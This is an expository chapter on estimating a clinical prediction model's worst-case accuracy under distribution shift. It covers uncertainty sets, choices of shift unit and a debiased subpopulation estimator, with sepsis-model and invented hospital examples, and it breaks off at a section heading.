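# Estimating a model's worst accuracy under plausible distribution shift

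## What the reviewer is asked to estimate

Developers usually measure a prediction model's accuracy on a labelled test set, a sample of cases with recorded right answers. The result applies to the population those cases came from, the *test distribution*. The model is often used on a different population, such as one with older patients or doctors who order different tests, and its accuracy there may be lower. Any such difference is a *distribution shift*. Worst-case evaluation deals with shifts that nobody has observed yet. A reviewer limits how far the population may move from the test distribution, then estimates the model's lowest possible accuracy within that limit.

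A model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows why such a number is useful. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Its coefficients were static, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so every hospital ran the same model. Epic's own studies at three sites found an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. (AUROC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65, with far more spread between sites than chance would produce. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues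 (2026) ran the original model silently alongside its successor at four US health systems and found values from 0.65 to 0.84. The successor scored higher, from 0.82 to 0.92, but each site had tuned it on its own records, so those figures describe four slightly different models. AUROC differs from accuracy because it compares pairs of patients, but both depend on which patients the model scores.

### One hospital's accuracy

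Suppose a hospital has found a diagnostic model accurate on its own patients, and other hospitals now want to use it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) calls even a test on outside patients "only a snapshot" if it comes from a single place and time. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over the years.

One example is a deep-learning model that detects fractures in hip radiographs, which reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test split. When researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on age, sex, body mass, recent falls and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance came from how hospitals handled their patients, which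 may differ at another hospital. A test set ten times larger from the same population would only have made the 0.78 estimate more precise.

Van Calster and colleagues and Wong and colleagues recommend testing a model again at each new site. Hospitals that can do this should, but many cannot, or cannot do it in time. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, 2.2% of hospital encounters met the criteria for sepsis, so following the rule there would mean labelling roughly 4,500 to 9,100 encounters. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* lists shortages of staff, infrastructure, money and data at rural US hospitals.

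Yet hospitals normally use models tested elsewhere. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI get models from the vendor of their record system. Local checks are common but far from universal. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of hospitals using machine learning in 2024 said they had evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports lower rates of local checks at rural hospitals and in poor areas.

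Some of the data cannot exist before the decision to deploy. Wong and colleagues collected theirs after the new sepsis model was in use, and they warn that its alerts may have affected when doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. Those orders helped define a sepsis case in the study. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give an example from lending, where nobody can ethically force customers to change their spending habits to see how a loan model performs.

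The results of a local test also go out of date. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, predicted 5.6% mortality in Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, when the observed rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the observed rate had fallen to 2.8%. A hospital that validated the model in 2001 would still have had reason to ask how much worse its performance could get.

### Reweighting the test set

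A model $M$ receives information $X$ about a patient whose true diagnosis is $Y$. The *loss* $\ell(Y, M(X))$ measures the model's error on that case; for accuracy, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y, M(X))]$ is the average loss over the test distribution $P$, and the average loss over the test set estimates it. Accuracy is 1 minus the expected loss.

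In an invented test set of 1,000 patients, 800 come from the emergency department and 200 from the wards. The model makes 40 errors on the emergency patients and 60 on the ward patients, so its accuracy is 95% for the first group, 70% for the second and 90% overall. Such a gap is plausible because Wong and colleagues found that the newer sepsis model performed better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Suppose a second hospital has equal numbers of emergency and ward patients.

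| | Emergency department | Wards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Share of test population | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share at second hospital | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Density ratio | 0.625 | 2.5 | |
| Reweighted errors | 25 | 150 | 175 |

The *density ratio* is how many times more common a kind of case is after the shift than before it. Ward patients go from 20% to 50% of cases, so their ratio is 2.5, and each error on a ward patient counts 2.5 times. The reweighted total is 175 errors per 1,000, an accuracy of 82.5%. The model and its accuracy within each group stay the same.

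With many kinds of case the arithmetic is the same. If $Q$ is the shifted distribution and $w$ the density ratio of $Q$ to $P$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[w \cdot \ell] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i .$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. It makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate relies on fewer patients. In the example, the 95% margin of error grows from about 2 percentage points to about 3, since half the estimate depends on 200 ward cases.

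More importantly, reweighting by group is correct only if each group still contains the same sort of cases. In one study covered by *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an image classifier was tested on a new group of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity (accuracy among people with the condition) stayed at about 85%, but its specificity (accuracy among people without it) fell from 94% to 70%. A reviewer who had sorted the original test cases only into sick and healthy would not have forecast an accuracy much below 85% for any mix of the two, yet the true accuracy in a mostly healthy population would have been close to 70%. The healthy cases had changed, perhaps because the patients were older, and a density ratio that ignored age could not have detected that.

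### The worst case over a set

In the example somebody supplied the second hospital's mix of patients. Usually nobody can, and the reviewer replaces the single distribution $Q$ with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of shifted distributions over which to look for the worst case. The worst-case loss is

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(Y, M(X))\right],$$

where the supremum is the largest expected loss in the set, or the value the losses approach if no single distribution attains it. For accuracy, 1 minus this quantity is the *worst-case accuracy*.

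Suppose the reviewer considers all populations in which the share $s$ of ward patients is between 10% and 40%. Accuracy at share $s$ is $0.95(1-s) + 0.70s$, or $0.95 - 0.25s$. It falls as $s$ grows, so the worst case is 40% ward patients, where accuracy is 85%. If the deployment population is in this set, the model will be at least that accurate there, apart from sampling error. It may well do better, since 85% is a lower bound rather than a prediction. The bound does not apply if the hospital turns out to have 60% ward patients.

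The reviewer has to evaluate a model they cannot alter, using one labelled test set and no sample from the deployment, not even an unlabelled one. Subbaswamy and colleagues, who try their method on a sepsis model, describe this as the position of a third-party reviewer such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which funded the work. The reviewer may not need to see the model. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, point out that their methods need only the loss on each case and the variables whose distribution may shift. This helps when the model is proprietary, as the sepsis model is.

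### Neighbouring tasks

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces most of the mathematics to robust optimisation, where Soyster proposed in 1973 to choose the decision that does best under the worst value of an unknown quantity. In 1958, Scarf had already chosen a newsvendor's stock level by assuming the worst distribution of demand with a given mean and variance. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, including some implausible ones, and in 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues turned to sets containing every distribution within a chosen distance of a reference distribution. The reviewer's *shift size*, the number that limits how far the population may move, comes from that distance.

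In machine learning the decision is the model itself. Robust training looks for

$$\inf_{M} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(Y, M(X))\right],$$

the model whose worst case is least bad. The reviewer has no infimum to take, since the model is fixed, and is left with the inner problem. This sounds like the easier half, but it asks more of the estimate. Training can succeed by pushing down an upper bound on the worst-case loss, even a loose one, whereas a reviewer who reports a loose bound may reject a sound model. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that earlier work had paid little attention to estimating the worst-case loss accurately.

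The reviewer's set covers real differences between populations, whereas the set in some training methods covers only the error from a finite sample and shrinks as data accumulate. Another 10,000 patients from the first hospital would make the worst-case estimate more precise, but would not make the second hospital's patients more like the first's.

A more closely related problem is predicting accuracy on a *known* target, such as a deployment site that has supplied patient data but no diagnoses. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) do this for medical and other images in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They adjust the model's confidence scores, class by class, until the average confidence matches the true accuracy on labelled source data. They then average the adjusted scores over the target's unlabelled images to estimate accuracy there. They report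 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use the density ratio directly. They also handle a common flaw in medical data, which is that diagnoses exist only for patients whom someone decided to test. Their formula for the target loss is an average over the source population $S$. With $w$ again for the density ratio, now of target to source, it reads

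$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\, w(X)\,\ell \; \frac{D}{e(X)} \,\right].$$

In the fraction, $D$ is 1 for patients with a recorded outcome and 0 for the rest, and $e(X)$ is the chance that a source patient with features $X$ has a recorded outcome. If doctors tested half of the source patients with the same features, each tested patient counts twice. The formula assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of disease in both places, and that testing depends on nothing relevant outside those features. Ulichney and Coston note that neither assumption can be tested directly with observable data.

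A reviewer should use unlabelled target data where they exist, because they make it possible to estimate $w$, the ratio that a worst-case estimate has to leave free to vary. But a hospital that has not yet decided to buy may not have sent any data, and data on the patients of 2030 cannot be collected yet.

### Why the set needs a limit

Worst-case accuracy is useless if the density ratio can take any value. In the invented test set, the model makes 100 errors. Giving each of those patients a density ratio of 10 and everyone else a ratio of 0 produces a valid probability distribution containing only patients the model gets wrong, so its accuracy there is zero. The same construction gives zero for a model that is right 60% of the time and for one that is right 99.9% of the time, so an unrestricted worst case can't be used to compare them.

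Restricting what may change helps, but the size of the change still needs a limit. If only the mix of emergency and ward patients may change, the worst case without a limit is a hospital with only ward patients, where accuracy is 70%. Thams and colleagues consider a model that uses a doctor's order for a laboratory test as a clue to disease, and they let only the ordering of tests change. Without a limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which they rightly call implausible. The same difficulty arises outside worst-case methods. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which estimates performance on a target with unlabelled data, starts from the point that the problem has no well-defined answer if the target may differ from the source in any way.

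Statistics can supply accuracy as a function of shift size, with a margin of error at each point, whatever unit the reviewer chooses for the size. In the example, accuracy is $0.95 - 0.25s$, which gives 87.5% if ward patients may reach 30% of the population and 82.5% if they may reach half. The limit on that share has to come from people who know the other hospitals, because the 1,000 test cases came from one hospital and contain no information on how much the share varies among the others.

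## Choosing what may change and how to measure the change

To limit a shift, a reviewer has to decide which features of the population may change and what unit to measure the change in. In the example below, one model has a worst-case accuracy of 76% or 83.5% at the same shift size, depending on which features may change. A shift of size 0.1 can lower accuracy by just over one percentage point or by almost seventeen, depending on the unit.

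### Fixed variables, changing variables and the rest

Subbaswamy and colleagues sort everything recorded about a patient, including the diagnosis, into three sets. The *fixed variables* $Z$ keep the distribution they have in the test population. The *changing variables* $W$ may become more or less common among patients with the same $Z$. (The paper calls them immutable and mutable.) The remaining variables make up $V$. Any distribution then splits into three factors,

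$$P(X, Y) = P(V \mid W, Z)\; P(W \mid Z)\; P(Z),$$

and the shift replaces the middle one, $P(W \mid Z)$, with some other distribution $Q(W \mid Z)$. The outer two stay as they are.

A hypothetical hospital has two equally large groups of patients, A and B. Doctors order a laboratory test for 20% of group A and 60% of group B. The model's error rate depends on the group and on whether the patient had the test.

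| | Share of patients | Error rate | Errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, tested | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| A, not tested | 40% | 5% | 20 |
| B, tested | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| B, not tested | 20% | 20% | 40 |
| Total | 100% | 12% | 120 |

The model's accuracy is 88%. Suppose the reviewer wants to know how accurate it would be where doctors order the test differently. $Z$ is the patient's group, $W$ is whether a doctor ordered the test, and $V$ consists of the test result, the other symptoms and the diagnosis. Only the testing rate within each group changes. The groups stay equal in size, and the four error rates stay the same because $P(V \mid W, Z)$ does.

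Other choices of $Z$ and $W$ give the kinds of shift that earlier work studied. In a *joint shift*, $Z$ is empty and $W$ contains every variable, so even the error rates in the table may change. In a *marginal shift*, $Z$ is also empty, but $W$ contains only some of the variables. If these are the model's inputs $X$, statisticians call the shift covariate shift. The mix of patients changes, but patients with the same inputs still have the same chance of disease. If $W$ is the diagnosis alone, only the prevalence of the disease changes. In a *conditional shift*, $Z$ contains at least one variable, as in the shift in testing within each group.

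Subbaswamy and colleagues used real data to find the 60% of patients on whom a diagnostic model did worst. These patients' ages differed substantially from those in the full test set when all the features could shift, but the age distribution stayed the same when only test ordering could shift. A reviewer who uses a covariate shift to study test-ordering habits may therefore get an answer about older patients instead.

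Sometimes nobody knows which variables will change. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, suggest grouping cases by time and place of collection, since cases from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together. The group label is $W$.

### When a shift is a change of policy

A shift in $P(W \mid Z)$ describes a population with a different mix of tested and untested patients. The reviewer often wants to use it to predict what would happen if doctors changed their ordering policy, which is valid only if $Z$ contains enough to remove confounding. Confounding arises when some other factor affects both who gets the test and how well the model does.

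Suppose one in five patients in group A has confusing symptoms, and doctors test exactly those patients. Whether or not a patient is tested, the model gets 30% of the confusing cases wrong and 5% of the others. These rates match the table's figures for group A. If doctors test twice as many patients in the group, the extra tests go to patients without confusing symptoms, and the error rate stays at 10%. Reweighting the test set would double the weight of the patients with confusing symptoms and give an error rate of 15%.

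The remedy is to record whether symptoms are confusing and include that in $Z$. In this extreme case, doing so also reveals a gap in the data, because the test set has no tested patients with clear symptoms and no untested patients with confusing ones.

Subbaswamy and colleagues give a formal condition for a single variable $W$. If there are no hidden common causes and $Z$ contains every variable that $W$ does not affect, a shift in $P(W \mid Z)$ is the same as a change to the process that sets $W$. With hidden common causes, $Z$ has to contain the variables connected to $W$ through them, along with the direct causes of $W$ and of those variables. $Z$ can also include other variables that come before $W$ in the causal order. Antibiotics that a doctor gave because of the test result don't belong in $Z$, because they come after the result and keeping them fixed would rule out part of what the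 new policy changes.

In the sepsis study, the fixed variables were demographics and whether the patient had sepsis. If disease status had not been fixed and doctors mostly tested sicker patients, a shift towards more testing would have added sepsis cases to the population, even though ordering a test doesn't cause sepsis.

An estimate with some confounding left can still be useful. It applies to a hospital with more patients like the tested ones, whatever the reason, but it does not predict the effect of a new policy for ordering tests.

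### Shares and density ratios

The simplest way to state a shift's size is as a *subpopulation share*, $1-\alpha$, where a smaller share means a larger shift. At a share of 0.5, the reviewer finds the half of the test population on which the model does worst and treats it as the whole deployment population.

Let $h(W, Z)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of patients with given values of $W$ and $Z$ that the reviewer keeps. To leave the fixed variables alone, the reviewer must keep the same share at every value of $Z$:

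$$\mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z) \mid Z] = 1-\alpha .$$

Dividing by the share turns the kept patients into a full population, so the density ratio is $w = h/(1-\alpha)$. Since $h$ is at most 1,

$$w \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The converse also holds. If a shift leaves the distribution of $Z$ unchanged and its density ratio $w$ never exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$, then $h = (1-\alpha)w$ lies between 0 and 1 and selects a share $1-\alpha$ of the population. So finding the worst half of the population is the same problem as finding the worst population in which no kind of case becomes more than twice as common. For a share of 0.2, no kind of case can become more than five times as common.

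The worst-case population is easy to find by hand. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) describes a procedure that ranks cases by loss and, starting with the highest, gives each kind of case the largest density ratio allowed until the new population's probabilities sum to one. The last kind of case included may get a smaller ratio, and everything below it gets zero.

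In the invented hospital at a share of 0.5, a joint shift lets the reviewer pick patients one by one. Out of 1,000 patients, the worst group of 500 contains the 120 the model gets wrong and any 380 others. The error rate in that group is 120/500, or 24%, so the accuracy is 76%.

If only group and testing may shift, the reviewer can choose only how many patients to take from each row of the table. The 500 patients that give the lowest accuracy are all 100 tested patients in A, all 200 untested patients in B and 200 of the tested patients in B. The model makes 30 + 40 + 20 = 90 errors on them, so its accuracy is 82%.

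If only testing may shift, the reviewer has to keep 250 patients from each group. From A, the reviewer keeps the 100 tested patients and 150 untested ones, with 37.5 expected errors. From B, the reviewer keeps the 200 untested patients and 50 tested ones, with 45 expected errors. The total is 82.5 expected errors among 500 patients, an accuracy of 83.5%.

| | Test population | Group and testing may shift | Only testing may shift |
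|---|---|---|---|
| A, tested | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| A, not tested | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| B, tested | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| B, not tested | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 82% | 83.5% |

In the last column, doctors test 40% of group A instead of 20%, and 20% of group B instead of 60%. Clinicians can understand this scenario and judge whether any hospital works that way. The 76% figure is much harder to discuss with them because it comes from a population selected by whether the model was wrong, and clinical variables may not explain why those patients became more common.

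In general, moving a variable from $V$ to $W$ lets the reviewer choose patients more finely, so the worst-case accuracy falls or stays the same. Moving a variable from $W$ to $Z$ adds a restriction, so the worst-case accuracy rises or stays the same. This explains the order of the results. In this example the reviewer has the exact error rate in every row, but with real data those rates also need to be estimated.

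### Other units of size

Several other units are averages over the test population of some function of the density ratio. Kuhn and colleagues define the usual ones in a way that amounts to

$$\text{total variation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\lvert w-1\rvert, \qquad \text{chi-square} = \mathbb{E}_P\left[(w-1)^2\right], \qquad \text{Kullback-Leibler} = \mathbb{E}_P[w \log w],$$

for shifts that add no new kinds of case. All three are zero when nothing changes. Total variation is the fraction of the population that would have to be swapped for other patients. Equivalently, it is the largest change in the probability of any event, which is how *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines it. Chi-square squares the change in the density ratio, so it rises quickly when a rare kind of case becomes common. Kullback-Leibler divergence also penalises large ratios, but less severely.

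These units ignore how similar two patients are. Replacing a 70-year-old with a 71-year-old counts as much as replacing them with a newborn. *Wasserstein distance* takes similarity into account. It is the average distance the patients' values would have to move to turn one population into the other, using the cheapest way of pairing them up:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert ,$$

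where $\pi$ pairs each patient $x$ in the old population with a patient $x'$ in the new one. If a tenth of the patients become five years older and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.5 years. With more than one variable, somebody has to decide how many years of age count as much as one degree of fever. The new patients also need not resemble anyone in the test set, so weighting the existing cases is not enough, and methods for this unit need further assumptions about the model and the diagnoses.

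A *shift parameter* $\delta$ measures how far one named quantity moves. For test orders, this quantity could be the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that a doctor orders the test. Adding 0.98 to the log-odds raises group A's testing rate from 20% to 40%, and subtracting 1.79 lowers group B's from 60% to 20%. The worst testing shift at a share of 0.5 therefore moves the two groups in opposite directions. Using one $\delta$ for both groups would exclude this shift, which may be sensible if a hospital tends to order either more tests for everyone or fewer for everyone.

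### When everything may shift

Worst-case accuracy under joint shifts has short formulas. Let $e$ be the model's error rate on the test distribution. For accuracy, the loss is always 0 or 1, so the only parts of the population that matter are the fraction $e$ that the model gets wrong and the fraction $1-e$ that it gets right.

Hu and colleagues prove that some worst-case distribution gives a single density ratio to all the cases the model gets wrong and a single ratio to all those it gets right. If the ratios vary within either group, replacing them with their average leaves the error rate unchanged and cannot increase the size of the shift, because the functions that define these measures of shift size are convex. The only unknown left is the new error rate $e'$, since the density ratio is $e'/e$ for wrong cases and $(1-e')/(1-e)$ for right ones, where $e$ is the original error rate.

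For shares, the ratio $e'/e$ can be at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, so $e' = e/(1-\alpha)$. For total variation of size $\rho$, the definition gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lvert e'-e\rvert + \lvert (1-e')-(1-e)\rvert\right) = e'-e ,$$

so $e' = e + \rho$. For chi-square it gives

$$\frac{(e'-e)^2}{e} + \frac{(e'-e)^2}{1-e} = \frac{(e'-e)^2}{e(1-e)} ,$$

and setting this equal to $\rho$ gives $e' = e + \sqrt{\rho\, e(1-e)}$. Kullback-Leibler has no such formula, but a computer can quickly find the $e'$ above $e$ that solves

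$$e'\log\frac{e'}{e} + (1-e')\log\frac{1-e'}{1-e} = \rho .$$

No error rate can exceed 1, so each result has a cap there.

| Unit | Worst-case error | With $e$ = 12% and size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share $1-\alpha$ | $\min(1,\; e/(1-\alpha))$ | 13.3% (for $\alpha$ = 0.1) |
| Total variation | $\min(1,\; e+\rho)$ | 22% |
| Chi-square | $\min(1,\; e+\sqrt{\rho\, e(1-e)})$ | 22.3% |
| Kullback-Leibler | solution of the equation above | about 28.7% |

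The only information these formulas use about the model is its test error, so a reviewer could calculate the worst case from the accuracy in a vendor's brochure. Two models that are both 88% accurate get the same worst case, even if one makes its errors evenly across patients and the other makes nearly all of them on untested patients in group B. Hu and colleagues show that ranking models by their worst-case error under a joint shift also gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, until the worst-case error reaches 100%. A reviewer therefore can't use the calculation to tell which of two models is more robust to a shift.

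Restricting what may change makes the result informative. Hu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on several benchmark datasets and computed the worst error when only the mix of classes could shift, by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of up to 0.5. The error rose from 15.3% to 30.4% on the *adult* dataset and from 14.3% to 36.6% on *letter*, so the *letter* classifier depends more on the mix of classes. A joint shift of the same size in inputs and classes would raise the errors to about 59% and 57%, which hides this difference because *adult* still has the higher error, as it did before the shift.

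For chi-square, Hu and colleagues derive a formula that explains the difference. When only the mix of groups may change, and the shift is small enough that no group's weight falls to zero, the worst-case error is

$$e + \sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error rate across groups, counting each group by its size. Across the four rows of the invented hospital, $\sigma$ is 8.1 percentage points, and a size of 0.1 gives a worst-case error of 14.6%. A joint shift treats every patient as a separate group. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, or 32.5 points, and the result is 22.3%. Most of the drop under the joint shift therefore comes from differences between patients in the same row, which group and testing do not explain.

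### A size needs a unit

Total variation and chi-square gave almost the same answer at a size of 0.1 by coincidence. The two formulas agree when $\rho = e(1-e)$, which is 0.106 for this model. At a size of 0.001, total variation allows the error to rise by 0.1 points and chi-square by 1 point, because the chi-square increase grows with the square root of the size.

Naming the unit may not be enough either, because definitions differ. Gotoh and colleagues define total variation without the factor of ½ and chi-square with it. Under their definitions, a size of 0.1 gives a worst-case error of 17% instead of 22% for total variation, and 26.5% instead of 22.3% for chi-square. Shares can be misread by confusing $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$. The worst-case error is 13.3% if 0.1 is $\alpha$, but 100% if 0.1 is $1-\alpha$, the share that remains.

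Converting between units doesn't fully solve the problem, because each conversion loses information. For example, the model's error rate was 16.5% in the population where only testing shifted. The size of that shift can be calculated in every unit, but a reviewer who knew only the size, and allowed for any joint shift as large, would get a much higher worst-case error rate.

| Unit | Size of the testing shift | Worst error for any joint shift of that size |
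|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.5 | 24% |
| Chi-square | 0.46 | 34% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.22 | 38% |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 42% |

Some conversions do hold for every shift. If no density ratio exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$, then total variation is at most $\alpha$, chi-square at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and Kullback-Leibler at most $\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, these limits are 0.5, 1 and 0.69. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.1 therefore limits total variation to 0.224 and the error to 34.4%. This bound is loose, since the exact maximum is 28.7%. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* collects many more such relationships.

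A small total variation does not limit the density ratio. Suppose a disease goes from 1 patient in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Only about 1% of the population has changed, so total variation is 0.01 and Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.04. Chi-square divergence is 0.98, and the density ratio for the disease is 100, so including this shift requires a share of 0.01 or less. A reviewer worried about outbreaks of rare diseases would miss this shift with a share of 0.5 but include it with a total variation limit of only 0.01.

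The unit also affects which population is the worst. If only the mix of the four rows may change, a total variation of 0.1 moves 10% of all patients from the best row, untested patients in A, to the worst row, tested patients in A. Group B does not change. A chi-square size of 0.1 gives nearly the same error (14.6%, against 14.5% for total variation) but changes every row a little. Gotoh and colleagues show that, for small shifts, the total-variation result depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest loss, while the chi-square result depends on the spread of all the losses. A model that fails badly on one small group can therefore look fragile under total variation and fairly robust under chi-square.

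The choice matters even more for losses without an upper limit, such as the error in a predicted hospital bill. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that for some common models of quantities that occasionally take very large values, including the lognormal distribution, even the smallest Kullback-Leibler limit admits alternatives with an infinite average. A chi-square limit around a lognormal distribution is too restrictive, because it leaves out alternatives with much heavier tails. Accuracy avoids the infinite averages because the loss on any one answer is at most 1.

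Units also differ in whether they allow cases absent from the test population. Shares, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler do not, because any such case would make the shift infinitely large. If a model made no errors in the test population, its worst-case error in these units would be zero for a shift of any finite size. Total variation and Wasserstein distance allow new kinds of cases. With a total variation of 0.1, up to a tenth of the new population could be patients unlike any in the test population, and the model might be wrong about all of them.

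## Estimating worst-case accuracy over subpopulations of a given size

In the invented hospital, a reviewer could find the worst half of the population by hand because the table listed the error rate in each of its four rows. This is rarely possible with real records. If doctors order tests based on age, history and vital signs, hardly any two patients share the same values, and the reviewer sees only whether the model was right or wrong for each patient. The reviewer therefore has to estimate the error rate for each kind of patient from similar patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues developed a way to do this with machine learning and still put a margin of error on the result.

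### The maximisation and its dual

Let $\mu(W,Z) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid W,Z]$ be the *conditional expected loss*. For accuracy, this is the model's error rate among patients with the same changing variables $W$ and fixed variables $Z$. The worst-case loss at a share of $1-\alpha$ is

$$R_\alpha = \sup_{h}\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\mid Z] = 1-\alpha ,$$

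where $h$ is again the fraction of each kind of patient that the reviewer keeps.

With continuous variables there are infinitely many functions $h$ to search. The *dual* problem replaces this search with a search for a threshold. Suppose that keeping a patient costs $\eta(Z)$, a price that depends only on the fixed variables. A kept patient then contributes $\mu - \eta$, so the best policy is to keep everyone whose $\mu$ is above the price. Choosing the prices that make the total as small as possible gives

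$$R_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z))_+}{1-\alpha} + \eta(Z)\right],$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The two problems have the same answer because the first is a linear programme. The best $\eta(Z)$ is a conditional quantile, meaning that among patients with the same $Z$, a share $1-\alpha$ have an error rate above it. Statisticians have a standard tool for estimating such thresholds, quantile regression.

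In the invented hospital, with a share of 0.5 and only testing allowed to shift, the worst half of group A includes all the tested patients and some untested ones. The threshold $\eta$ is therefore the untested patients' error rate, 5%, and the formula gives $2 \times 0.2 \times (30\%-5\%) + 5\% = 15\%$. In group B, $\eta$ is the tested patients' error rate, 10%, so the formula gives $2 \times 0.4 \times (20\%-10\%) + 10\% = 18\%$. The average of the two groups is 16.5%, which matches the calculation by hand.

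### Why plugging in the estimates fails

The obvious procedure is to estimate $\mu$, use it to estimate $\eta$, and put both into the formula. This works well with a handful of categories. With many variables, the reviewer needs a flexible machine-learning method, and two properties of such methods cause problems.

One is *regularisation*, which pulls estimates towards each other to avoid fitting noise. Suppose it pulls every row of the table halfway towards the average for its group, which is 10% in A and 14% in B. The estimates become 20% and 7.5% in A, and 17% and 12% in B. The formula then gives a worst-case error of 14.25%. The ordinary error is 12% and the true worst case is 16.5%, so the reviewer would find only half of the increase.

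Noise in the estimates can instead make the worst-case error look too high. If the model gets 12% of every kind of patient wrong, its error on the worst half of the population is 12%. But if the estimates happen to be 8% for one half and 16% for the other, the formula returns 16%.

More data reduces both errors, but slowly. A typical flexible method might have an error that shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of test cases. Going from 1,000 cases to a million then cuts the error by a factor of 10, but it cuts the usual margin of error, which shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, by a factor of 32. With enough data, the margin of error would be smaller than the error itself, so the reviewer would report a narrow interval that misses the true value.

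### Sample splitting and the correction term

Subbaswamy and colleagues first divide the test cases into folds (ten in their sepsis study). For each fold they estimate $\mu$ and $\eta$ on the other folds, so a patient's own result never influences the error rate predicted for that patient. They then select the patients whose estimate $\hat\mu_i$ is at least the threshold $\hat\eta_i$, setting $\hat h_i = 1$ for these and 0 for the rest. With folds of equal size, the estimate is

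$$\hat R_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i)_+}{1-\alpha} + \hat\eta_i + \frac{\hat h_i}{1-\alpha}\,(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)\right].$$

The first two terms are the plug-in formula. The last term corrects it by adding the difference between the selected patients' actual and predicted losses.

In the regularised example, the smoothed estimates still rank the rows correctly, so the reviewer selects the right patients. The selected patients in A have a predicted error rate of 12.5% and an actual rate of 15%, while those in B have a predicted rate of 16% and an actual rate of 18%. The average correction of 2.25 points raises the estimate from 14.25% to the true 16.5%. In the noise example, the selected half has a predicted error rate of 16% and an actual rate of 12%, and the correction lowers the estimate by those 4 points.

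Rearranging the formula shows why this works. The estimate $\hat\mu_i$ cancels, leaving

$$\hat R_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\hat h_i\,\ell_i}{1-\alpha} + \hat\eta_i\left(1-\frac{\hat h_i}{1-\alpha}\right)\right].$$

The first part is the actual loss of the selected patients. The second part averages to zero if the selection contains the right share of patients at every value of $Z$. Errors in $\hat\mu$ therefore matter only through the choice of patients. A small error affects only patients close to the threshold, and swapping one of them for another barely changes the average. Small errors in the machine-learned parts thus have no first-order effect on the result, and statisticians call such an estimator *debiased*.

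### Conditions and margin of error

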